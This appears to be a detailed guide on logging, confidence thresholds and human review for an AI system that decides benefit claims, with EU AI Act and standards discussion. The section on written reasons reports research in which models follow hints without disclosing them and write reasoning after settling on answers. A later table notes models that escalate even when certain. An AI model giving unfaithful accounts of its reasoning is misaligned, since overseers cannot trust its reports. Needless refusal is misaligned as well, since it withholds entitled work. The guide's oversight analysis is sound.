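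The office can keep a shorter record for unflagged claims, but it still needs one. Suppose a claimant wins an appeal against a refusal that carried no flag. If the record includes the system's confidence, the office can see whether it was 91%, just above the threshold, or 99%. A confidence of 91% would be a reason to reconsider the threshold, while 99% would suggest that the system misread something without any sign of doubt, which a slightly higher threshold wouldn't have caught. If the office stored confidence only for flagged claims, it couldn't distinguish these cases or work out how many more claims a 95% threshold would send to reviewers. A log of handovers alone, like the disengagement reports that California has required from companies testing self-driving cars, has the same gap.

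The thin record needs the claim number, the time, the versions, references to the inputs, the answer, the confidence and the threshold. It can leave out the explanation and copies of documents. References stop working when someone deletes the documents, so the office should also select a small random share of unflagged claims at the moment of decision and store those in full. Audits can then use them to estimate missed errors.

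### Writing the confidence down first

The office should store the system's confidence before anyone knows whether its answer was right. An engineer trying to reconstruct it in May would probably be running a newer model, and the claim file would by then contain the reviewer's letter granting the benefit. Rerunning the claim might well return "grant" at 98%, however uncertain the system was in March.

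The system should also be unable to edit the entry afterwards. The office can give the system's account permission to add entries but not to change or delete them, and put another team in charge of the store. Each new entry can include a hash of the one before it. If someone alters an entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. A person who controlled the whole store could still recompute every later hash, so the office might send the latest hash to an outside auditor each week.

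This protects existing entries, but an auditor also needs to know about decisions missing from the log. The office can check for these by comparing the log with the letters it posted. If it posted 10,000 decision letters and the log holds 9,960 decisions, 40 are missing. The comparison takes little effort and detects gaps caused by software faults as well as tampering.

CEN-CENELEC's prEN ISO/IEC 24970 leaves the method largely open. Organisations must identify their own requirements for integrity and confidentiality. Their technical documentation must cover what happens when logging fails, for example because the log's memory is full. The benefits office must therefore choose whether to hold back letters until logging works again or send out decisions that nobody can later examine. Holding letters back is safer for refusals, but it delays payments to people entitled to them.

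### Whether the system's written reasons are true

The record contains two accounts of why the claim went to a reviewer. Ordinary software recorded the trigger after comparing the model's 62% confidence with the 90% threshold, so an auditor can verify it by repeating the comparison. The model wrote the explanation about the February payslip, which may not describe what lowered its confidence.

Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that a particular option is right, and checks whether the model follows the hint and mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that in experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Chen and colleagues in 2025, models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes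 a representative failure in which a misleading hint changes the final answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same.

This could easily happen in the benefits office. Suppose a caseworker's note in the file reads "probably over the limit". The system refuses the claim and cites only the payslips in its explanation. A reviewer who trusts the explanation will check the payslips and never consider the note.

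*Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates two conditions for faithful reasoning: the reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, and the model must use it to reach that answer. Reasoning can meet only the first condition, for example when the model settles on "refuse" before producing a sound-looking argument for it. A reviewer can't detect this by reading the text more carefully, because the argument does support the answer.

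*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several interventions that test whether a model needed its written reasoning. Researchers ask for an answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues (2026), whose work *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites, found that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

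Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx and colleagues, in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. So the written steps are probably more trustworthy when the system has to add up six irregular payslips than when it recognises a familiar type of claim. *Lie to Me* (2026) also treats faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and it cites work that found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings, without planted hints.

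Buying a larger model may not improve faithfulness. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that the evidence of unfaithfulness is strongest for larger models, whereas *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful. An office would have to test the model it uses.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that an office could use. The tester changes the factor that the explanation presents as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. For claim 48213, an engineer could replace the February payslip with one that matches January's and run the claim again. If the system still refuses at about 62%, the payslip was probably not the source of the doubt. The test takes only one extra run, but it requires the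 original documents, the same model and the same prompt, which is a practical reason to record all three. Until the explanations pass such tests, the office should store them as the model's text and not as the cause of the decision.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the Act would normally cover a benefits office in the EU. It divides the duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, such as an office that buys its system.

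| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

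Six months is the minimum retention period, but the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different one. The duty to keep logs covers only those the system generates automatically. If reviewers enter their verdicts in separate case software, those entries may fall outside the duty, even though the office needs them to calculate precision.

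The four Articles do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some of which would have begun on 2 August. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to listed uses such as benefit decisions, and the second to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

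The amendment did not change the wording of the four Articles (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). However, it allows the European Commission to limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others, for AI in certain regulated products if existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects. A benefits system is not a regulated product, so its duties would stay the same.

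Agents may fall outside the logging duties. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. If an agent that manages a company's files deletes the wrong folder, Article 12 may therefore not have required any log of what it did.

### Whether anyone must log doubt

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention confidence or abstention. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, summarises the three purposes the logs must serve: detecting risks and significant changes to the system, monitoring it once it is in use, and helping deployers oversee its operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must contain the times of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the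 people who verified the results.

Two draft standards would turn Article 12 into more detailed requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international draft that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are adopting in parallel. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* is a European draft that refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and connects it to the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard of this kind, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal duties.

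Neither standard was final in mid-2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national members and other interested parties comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development. Publication of the European versions is planned for 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1.

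These dates could change. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. If prEN 18229-1 takes that route, comments from the enquiry, including any that call for logging confidence, will have to wait for the next version.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 groups the triggers for a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its headings include software errors, possible attacks, model drift, unusual inputs and inputs from outside the system's domain, but not low confidence or abstention. The two input headings cover novel cases, but claim 48213 is ambiguous and has ordinary documents, so it might not set off any of these triggers. The reviewer's reversal would fit under human oversight, so a log that followed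 only the headings could include the reversal but omit the uncertainty that led to it.

VDE lists escalation among the information the draft requires, but as part of error handling, alongside retries and recovery steps. Deferring a claim because of uncertainty is not necessarily an error in this sense.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, leaves more room because it defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen, which could describe an abstention. Its headings for events to log cover hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by deployers, but again there is none for low confidence. The draft defines traceability by whether an authority or provider can verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, so a log could meet this definition without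 any confidence figures.

Both drafts tie the choice of logged events to risk, so a provider could decide that low confidence is relevant and log it. An office that needs the confidence figure should require it in the purchase contract, because neither Article 12 nor the headings of the two drafts guarantee it.

Some self-published proposals would make such logs compulsory. Goukassian, in *Ternary Moral Logic*, proposes that a system pause and record its hesitation whenever its confidence falls between the thresholds for refusing and going ahead, and that software block any action without a log entry. The proposal appears not to have been tested in real use, and its cost estimates are inconsistent. At its figures of 100,000 decisions per blockchain batch and $2 to $10 per batch, 10 billion decisions a day would cost at least $200,000 a day, but Goukassian gives the cost as about $200,000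 a year. Goukassian also claims that a missing log creates an irrebuttable presumption of fault under Article 12, which contains no such rule.

### What a fuller record costs

Storage is a minor expense for an office of this size. If a full record with copies of the documents took up 2 megabytes, 10,000 claims a week would fill about one terabyte a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Agents that save a screenshot at every step need far more space. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down.

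Reviewers' time costs more. If filling in the record takes 30 seconds per flagged claim, reviewers spend 10 hours a week on it, enough time for 100 more reviews at six minutes each. The software should therefore measure the time taken and fill in everything else it can, so that the reviewer enters only the verdict and a short reason.

Keeping detailed records conflicts with protecting personal data. Payslips and tenancy agreements reveal where people live, who employs them and sometimes whether they belong to a union. Every extra copy can leak, and EU data protection law still applies to anything the AI Act requires an office to log. Logging references and hashes instead of the documents themselves reduces the number of copies. The office can also delete names from old records and keep the answers, confidence and verdicts for analysis. But if it deletes the names before an appeal ends, it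 can't connect the appeal's outcome to the original decision.

Six months will be too short for some harms. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18229-1 would require providers to make it possible to keep logs long enough to identify and attribute irreversible harm. A claimant who loses a home after a wrong refusal may not find a lawyer until the following year. The office could set a different period for each field, such as two years for the answer and confidence but only until the appeal period ends for copies of payslips.

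The records also include how long each reviewer spent on each claim. Managers could use these times to measure performance, and reviewers who expect this may rush through the hard claims that most need their attention. The office can limit this by giving managers only team averages and letting only auditors see individual times.

Finally, the records can become evidence against the office. If it sends a refusal at 62% confidence and reviews the claim only afterwards, the claimant's lawyer can argue that the office knew the decision was doubtful. This gives managers a reason to log less, or to set the threshold so low that few decisions are flagged. But if the office doesn't record the confidence and threshold, it would struggle to defend a refusal issued at 98% confidence under a threshold it had set months earlier.

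## Setting the threshold for a flag

The flag threshold in the record of claim 48213 is 90% because a review costs the office $5 and an uncorrected error costs $50.

### The cost rule

If the system's answer has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, where *c_w* is the cost of an error. Sending it to a reviewer who always decides correctly costs *c_l*, the price of the review. The office should therefore defer when *c_l* is less than (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, which rearranges to

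*p* < 1 − *c_l* / *c_w*

At the office's prices, the threshold is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. Acting on claim 48213 at 62% confidence had an expected cost of $19, so a $5 review was worth it. At 95% confidence, the expected cost would have been $2.50, less than the cost of the review.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the confidence is calibrated. The rule is the same as Chow's with *t* set to the ratio of the two costs, which is 0.10 here.

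The office can estimate the cost of a review by timing its reviewers, but the cost of a wrong refusal is much harder to estimate because the losses, which may include missed rent or a lost home, don't appear in its accounts. The threshold should be 80% if an error costs $25, 95% if it costs $100, and 99% if it costs $500. Managers who can't agree on the cost of an error can work backwards from a threshold they find acceptable. For example, if they accept 80%, they are treating an error as no more costly than five reviews.

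### Imperfect reviewers and inflated confidence

Real reviewers miss some of the system's errors. If they miss a share *m*, a deferred claim costs the review plus the errors that survive it, *c_l* + *m*(1 − *p*)*c_w*. Setting this equal to the cost of acting gives a lower threshold:

*p* < 1 − *c_l* / (*c_w*(1 − *m*))

With *m* = 0.2, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.875 because each review prevents less harm, so fewer claims are worth reviewing. At *m* = 0.9, the threshold reaches zero, and the office would do better to send these reviewers no claims.

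Reviewers can also overturn right answers. If they do this to a share *f* of right answers, the threshold becomes (1 − *m* − *c_l*/*c_w*) / (1 − *m* + *f*). If reviewers miss 10% of errors and overturn 10% of right answers, the threshold falls to 0.80. This drop is larger than the one from missed errors alone because most claims near the threshold are right, so a careless reviewer has many chances to overturn a right answer.

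The office can estimate *m* with seeded cases, but moving the threshold may change *m*. Reviewers miss more when they are tired, and may also miss more when most of their cases call for the same answer. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their cases. A tentative explanation in the paper is that a long run of identical answers made people more likely to switch wrongly. If a new threshold fills the queue with wrong refusals, reviewers may start confirming some of them because they have overturned many in a row.

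Miscalibrated confidence moves the threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose the system's confidence figures are all 0.05 too high. Every claim with a true probability between 0.85 and 0.90 then passes a threshold of 0.90. Each has an expected error cost between $5 and $7.50, more than the review would have cost. If 400 such claims arrive in a week, spread evenly over the range, about 50 are wrong, and accepting all 400 costs the office about $500 more than reviewing them would have.

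Raising the threshold to 0.95 would cancel a constant bias of 5 points, but biases are seldom constant.

GPT-5-mini's confidence was lower than its accuracy on some loan decisions and higher than its accuracy on some moderation decisions. Moving the threshold to help with one would make the other worse, so the office should rescale the confidence separately for each type of claim.

### Choosing a point on the risk-coverage curve

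The cost rule requires reliable probabilities. If the office has a sample of past claims with known correct answers, it can instead choose a threshold by testing different ones on that sample. It sorts the claims by confidence and calculates the coverage and the risk (the error rate among unflagged claims) at each possible threshold.

Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. For the benefits office it might run like this, with reviewers who catch every error:

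| Coverage | Claims flagged | Missed errors | Risk | Error rate among the claims added to the queue | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 600 | 6.0% | – | $30,000 |
| 95% | 500 | 410 | 4.3% | 38% | $23,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 280 | 3.1% | 26% | $19,000 |
| 88% | 1,200 | 240 | 2.7% | 20% | $18,000 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 176 | 2.2% | 8% | $18,800 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 126 | 1.8% | 5% | $21,300 |

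Of these points, 88% coverage has the lowest total cost. A review saves more than it costs, on average, when the claim has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and the 800 claims added to the queue by lowering coverage from 88% to 80% fall below that (fifth column). Flag precision over the whole queue would still be 21% at 80% coverage, so a manager who looked only at that average would think the extra reviews worthwhile.

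The office may have too few reviewers to use the cheapest threshold. With 80 hours of review a week, it can check 800 claims, for a coverage of 92%. The AI is wrong on about 26% of the next claims it would flag, so one more hour of review would cost $50 and prevent about $130 of harm, which is a good argument for hiring. If the law or a contract limits the error rate instead, the office picks the highest coverage that stays within the limit, whatever the cost.

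No threshold can reach a strict limit without a minimum number of flags. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the floor as

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

where *μ* is the error rate without flags and *α* is the target. A perfect ranking, which flags only wrong answers, would reach it. To get from 6% to 2.7%, the office would have to flag at least 336 claims, and it actually flags 1,200. The difference is the price of an imperfect ranking. For one of Kotte's tasks, finding names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24%, so a 10% target required abstaining on at least 15.6% of cases. A model with 3 billion parameters had to abstain on at least 35.6%.

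### Guaranteeing an error rate

A threshold's 2.7% error rate on past claims may have been low by chance. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that account for this possibility when choosing the threshold, without assuming that the model's confidence is calibrated.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the user sets a target error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among the labelled cases that pass, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. Among the thresholds whose limit is within the target, it keeps the one with the highest coverage.

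Suppose the office wants to be 95% sure that no more than 3% of unflagged decisions are wrong. If 1,000 labelled claims pass a threshold, the office can be that sure only if 20 or fewer of them (2%) were decided wrongly. If 10,000 pass, 270 errors (2.7%) would be few enough. More labelled data therefore allows a less cautious threshold, but somebody has to establish the right answer for every labelled claim.

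Other versions give a weaker guarantee. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) works through a case with 300 labelled problems and a 6.5% target. The method allows at most 18 wrong answers to pass. A new problem is equally likely to take any place among the 301, so the chance that its answer is wrong and passes is at most 19/301, or 6.31%. This is an average over many repetitions, and any one batch can exceed it. The method also counts errors as a share of all problems, including those the system declined. By that measure, the benefits office's error rate is 2.4%, not 2.7%. An office that buys a system with a "guaranteed" error rate should ask whether the rate is a share of all cases or only of those the system answered.

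Both kinds of guarantee assume that the labelled cases and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with cards from one shuffled deck. A new eligibility rule, a recession or a redesigned form breaks the assumption. Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive did no better at any of seven settings, though it helped when the data changed gradually.

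Stricter methods can stay within the limit under such changes, partly by leaving questions unanswered. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested nine methods on 16 deliberately difficult orderings of medical and mathematics questions. A fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 14 of them. The paper's own method never did, but it answered no questions in nine of the 16. If that happened in the benefits office, staff would have 10,000 cases to review each week.

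The procedure can also fail more often than it should even when the data doesn't change. When Salem and colleagues drew labelled and test questions from the same pool, a single threshold exceeded the 10% target in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the permitted 5%. They attribute this to the small number of labelled questions. Chance variation in the test half probably contributed too. The search may also have contributed, because it tries 100 thresholds and can pick one that passed by luck. Kotte's procedure avoids that problem by starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure.

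### Leaving the threshold to the model

So far, ordinary software has compared the confidence with the threshold. Many agents have no such software, so the model itself decides when to ask for help, using a threshold that nobody chose.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in *Act or Escalate?*. They used records of human decisions on hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film ratings, and separately analysed a set of moral dilemmas. In each test, the model predicted the human's decision using a hint, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

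| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The last column applies the cost rule in reverse. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even when certain to be right. The figures are rough because the researchers fitted straight lines to escalation rates that sometimes rose and fell. Still, if an office with a 90% threshold replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, the model's threshold would fall from close to 90% to barely above 50%. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

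The researchers then told two models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They counted how often each model's choice agreed with the rule:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

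Qwen needed both the costs and room to reason about them. Even then, it made the wrong choice about one time in five.

Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model followed the rule almost perfectly, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

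The training therefore taught the model to apply a threshold but did not improve its estimates of its own accuracy. An office that can supply a reliable probability could have software compare it with the threshold at almost no cost, and the training would do little for an office that can't.

Writing the threshold into the prompt is unreliable too. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of small open models a scoring rule under which they should answer only above a stated probability of being correct. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models declined questions under a lenient threshold but answered the same questions under a stricter one. An office that saw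 abstention jump after it edited the prompt could easily mistake the effect of the wording for compliance with the threshold.

Larger models have shown a similar weakness. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and found that models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini hardly changed how often they abstained. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is 99% sure. When software applied that rule to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a very hard exam, but their confidence was inflated and every score stayed below zero, the score for never answering. Those models are no longer the newest, and Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to beat never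 answering at thresholds of 75% or 90%.

Moon's results also show that a threshold depends on good confidence figures. When an external threshold was used and confidence was rescaled on labelled questions from the same source, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as intended, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. When confidence was rescaled on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the model did worse at a threshold of 75% than if it had abstained every time. So the office should keep the threshold in software and rescale the confidence on its own claims.

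### When to flag regardless of confidence

As the cost of an error grows, the threshold approaches 100%. If an error costs $50,000 and a review costs $5, the office should act without review only above 99.99% confidence. That figure would be very hard to check, because the office would need about 30,000 cases without an error to show with 95% certainty that the error rate is below one in 10,000. For decisions like these, a fixed rule that sends every case to a person is more dependable than a very high threshold.

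*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists low confidence, irreversible operations and sensitive data as common triggers for stopping an agent. Novel cases should be added to these because the benefits office has no past outcomes against which to check a 95% confidence score on a new kind of claim. The office might therefore flag every decision to stop an existing payment, every claim under a scheme less than three months old, and every payment above a certain sum.

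Most of the decisions flagged by such rules will be right, which lowers flag precision. The office should calculate precision separately for each trigger, or managers may drop a sensible rule because it seems to find few errors.

### One threshold or two

A single confidence threshold treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally harmful. Suppose that half of the errors are wrong refusals costing $80 each, and half are wrong payments costing $20 each. The average is still $50, but the cost rule gives a confidence threshold of 93.75% for refusals and 75% for grants. The system therefore refuses a claim if the probability that the claimant is entitled is below 6.25%, grants it if that probability is above 75%, and sends everything in between to a reviewer. A single threshold of 90% would refuse some claims that a reviewer should see and use up reviewers' time on others that are safe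 enough to pay.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies such pairs of thresholds under a fixed review budget. When the aim is to maximise correct decisions, a review is worth min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability of one of the two outcomes. This value peaks at 50%, so the best band to review is centred there and one confidence threshold is enough. Two thresholds become useful when one kind of error is worse than the other, or when the aim is a measure such as F1, which combines precision and recall for one outcome.

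In simulations with 10,000 cases, lowering the lower threshold increased the number of true positives, while changing the upper threshold had little effect. This follows from the formula, which counts a true positive equally whether the system or a reviewer accepts it. The upper threshold matters for false positives, which in the benefits office are wrong payments. The simulations assume perfect calibration and reviewers who never err, so they show the most that review could achieve.

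### Agents that take many steps

An agent that is 99% confident in each step will never raise a flag if the threshold is 90% confidence. If its confidence is accurate and errors are independent, it will still make at least one mistake in about 40% of 50-step tasks. Tightening the threshold on each step causes unnecessary interruptions. If 2% of harmless steps are flagged, about 64% of flawless 50-step tasks will be interrupted.

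LEASH, in which a small model hands computer tasks to Claude Opus 5, sets the threshold on whole tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the small model on 99 practice tasks and recorded the highest uncertainty score in each task. To hand over a third of tasks, they set the threshold so that a third of these maximum scores exceeded it. A threshold based on the scores of individual steps would usually hand over more tasks than intended, because a single step above the threshold is enough to hand over the task.

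The system has two checks. The first examines the request before any work begins and is set to hand over 25% of tasks. The second monitors the remaining 75% and is set to hand over a third of them, for a total of 50%. In the tests, the actual share ranged from 43% to 64% across four small models, partly because the test tasks differed from the practice ones. An office with a fixed number of reviewers would need enough spare capacity to handle 64% of tasks instead of 50%.

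The timing of the handover also mattered. On the tasks that LEASH handed over most often, it succeeded 64.6% of the time at $0.67 per task. When the researchers shuffled the timing, success fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79. LEASH hands over to a stronger model, so these numbers don't apply directly to human reviewers, who would also need time to understand a half-finished task. LEASH's score predicts whether the small model will fail, so it is a poor guide to the benefit of a handover when the stronger model would fail too.

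### After a model update

A threshold is valid only for the model version it was set on. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when to offer a user help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold between them, and the models' headline scores didn't predict whether a threshold taken from another model would be too high or too low.

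Suppliers sometimes change a model without the customer doing anything. OpenAI says in its moderation service documentation that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. Such changes are most likely to affect cases near the threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied models that grade other models' work. Switching to a new version flipped more verdicts than rerunning the old one, by 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

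The office can check for this before it switches by running stored claims through both versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to an escalation. Suppose that, of 1,000 stored claims, the new version flags 70 that the old one didn't and stops flagging 20 others, so the share is 9%. The office should read those 90 claims and note that flags have risen from 120 to 170 per 1,000, which would add 50 hours of review a week. The statistic doesn't count claims that change from an unflagged grant to an unflagged refusal, so the office also has to compare the answers.

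The office needs to check continuously for changes in the claims themselves. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring recent cases in a rolling window and choosing the threshold again once they drift too far. The calculation takes little computing because it involves no retraining. Collecting recent claims with known answers takes the office more work.

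### When one threshold serves some people worse

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 1,000 of the office's weekly claims come from self-employed people, whose income is harder to read:

| | Self-employed | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Flagged | 300 (30%) | 900 (10%) |
| Wrong and flagged | 70 | 290 |
| Wrong and not flagged | 80 | 160 |
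| Risk among unflagged claims | 11.4% | 2.0% |

Self-employed claimants wait for a reviewer three times as often as other claimants, and those whose claims aren't flagged are almost six times as likely to get a wrong decision. The system is more overconfident about self-employed claims, so its decisions at 90% confidence are right less often for this group. Reviewing all 700 of their unflagged claims would cost $3,500 and prevent $4,000 of harm, even though the threshold looks right for the office as a whole.

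*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstaining on uncertain cases can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as it improves average accuracy. Abstaining worked better when the model was already equally accurate for every group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a further problem for small groups. The model has less data about their members, so it is less confident about them and abstains on them most often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls the result a two-track process, in which some people receive decisions made with AI and others receive unaided human ones. Whether the second track is worse depends on the reviewers and the length of the queue.

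Unequal flag rates don't always indicate unfairness. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined a system that predicts whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. The system abstained 19–22% of the time for every gender category, but its abstention rate rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because the older pupils had harder questions. The benefits office should therefore compare groups' error rates on unflagged claims as well as their flag rates.

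Separate thresholds for each group can correct the imbalance, but they require many more flags. In tests by Salem and colleagues on school science questions, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. Their method sets a threshold for each group and requires stronger evidence for each, so that the guarantees hold for all groups at once. For two of three models, it stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. The groups were levels of difficulty, not groups of people, so the increase in flags at a benefits office could be quite different.

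A small group may have too few labelled cases to support its own threshold. Even with no errors, it takes 29 labelled cases to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 10%, and 99 to show that it is below 3%. If the office has only 20 past claims from people on a rare disability scheme, it can't certify a threshold for them. It can send all their claims to reviewers until it has enough outcomes, or apply the general threshold without knowing how well it works for them.

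## Sorting flagged decisions and putting them before reviewers

With a 90% threshold, the benefits office flags 1,200 claims a week, which take 120 hours to review. Three reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on claims could review 900, leaving 300 unreviewed.

Carrying the 300 over to the next week doesn't help. The backlog would grow by 300 every week, and after ten weeks it would hold 3,000 claims, more than three weeks of work for the whole team.

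A fourth reviewer would bring capacity to exactly 1,200 claims a week. Based on the office's risk-coverage curve, the 300 flagged claims with the highest confidence contain about 66 errors. Reviewing them costs $1,500 and would prevent $3,300 of harm if the reviewer caught every error, so the office should hire if it can. Even with four reviewers, it would have no spare time to clear the backlog from a week with 1,300 flags.

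Until the fourth reviewer starts, the office has to choose which 300 claims to leave unreviewed. Choosing at random would miss about 90 errors, 24 more than choosing the 300 with the highest confidence. Sorting by confidence is therefore worth about $1,200 a week and costs almost nothing.

### Ranking claims by the value of a review

Confidence measures only how likely the system is to be wrong. The value of a review also depends on how much harm the error would do, whether the reviewer can correct it, and how long that takes. The expected benefit per minute combines all four:

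(chance of error × cost of an error × chance that the reviewer corrects it) ÷ minutes

Four flagged claims show how much this can change the order:

| Provisional decision | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Chance of correction | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an existing payment | 12% | $400 | 90% | 12 | $3.60 |
| Refuse claim 48213 (back payment) | 38% | $50 | 90% | 6 | $2.85 |
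| Grant a small one-off sum | 30% | $20 | 90% | 3 | $1.80 |
| Refuse a claim with a payslip missing | 45% | $50 | 20% | 15 | $0.30 |

Ranking by confidence would put the claim with the missing payslip first and the stopped payment last. In 21 minutes, a reviewer following that order would finish the missing-payslip claim and claim 48213, for an expected benefit of $21.60. A reviewer working in order of expected benefit per minute would finish the other three claims, for $65.70.

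Reviewers' time costs about $0.83 a minute, so the claim with the missing payslip isn't worth reviewing yet. An automatic letter asking for the payslip would be a better use of money. Once the payslip arrives, the reviewer is much more likely to reach the right answer, so the claim moves up the queue.

The office can get the average minutes and correction rate for each type of claim from its decision records. The cost of an error is a judgment, and changing it can change the order. If wrongly stopping a payment costs $200 instead of $400, that claim drops from first place to a tie for second. The formula also leaves out the harm done when a reviewer overturns a correct decision. Where this happens often, the office should subtract the expected harm.

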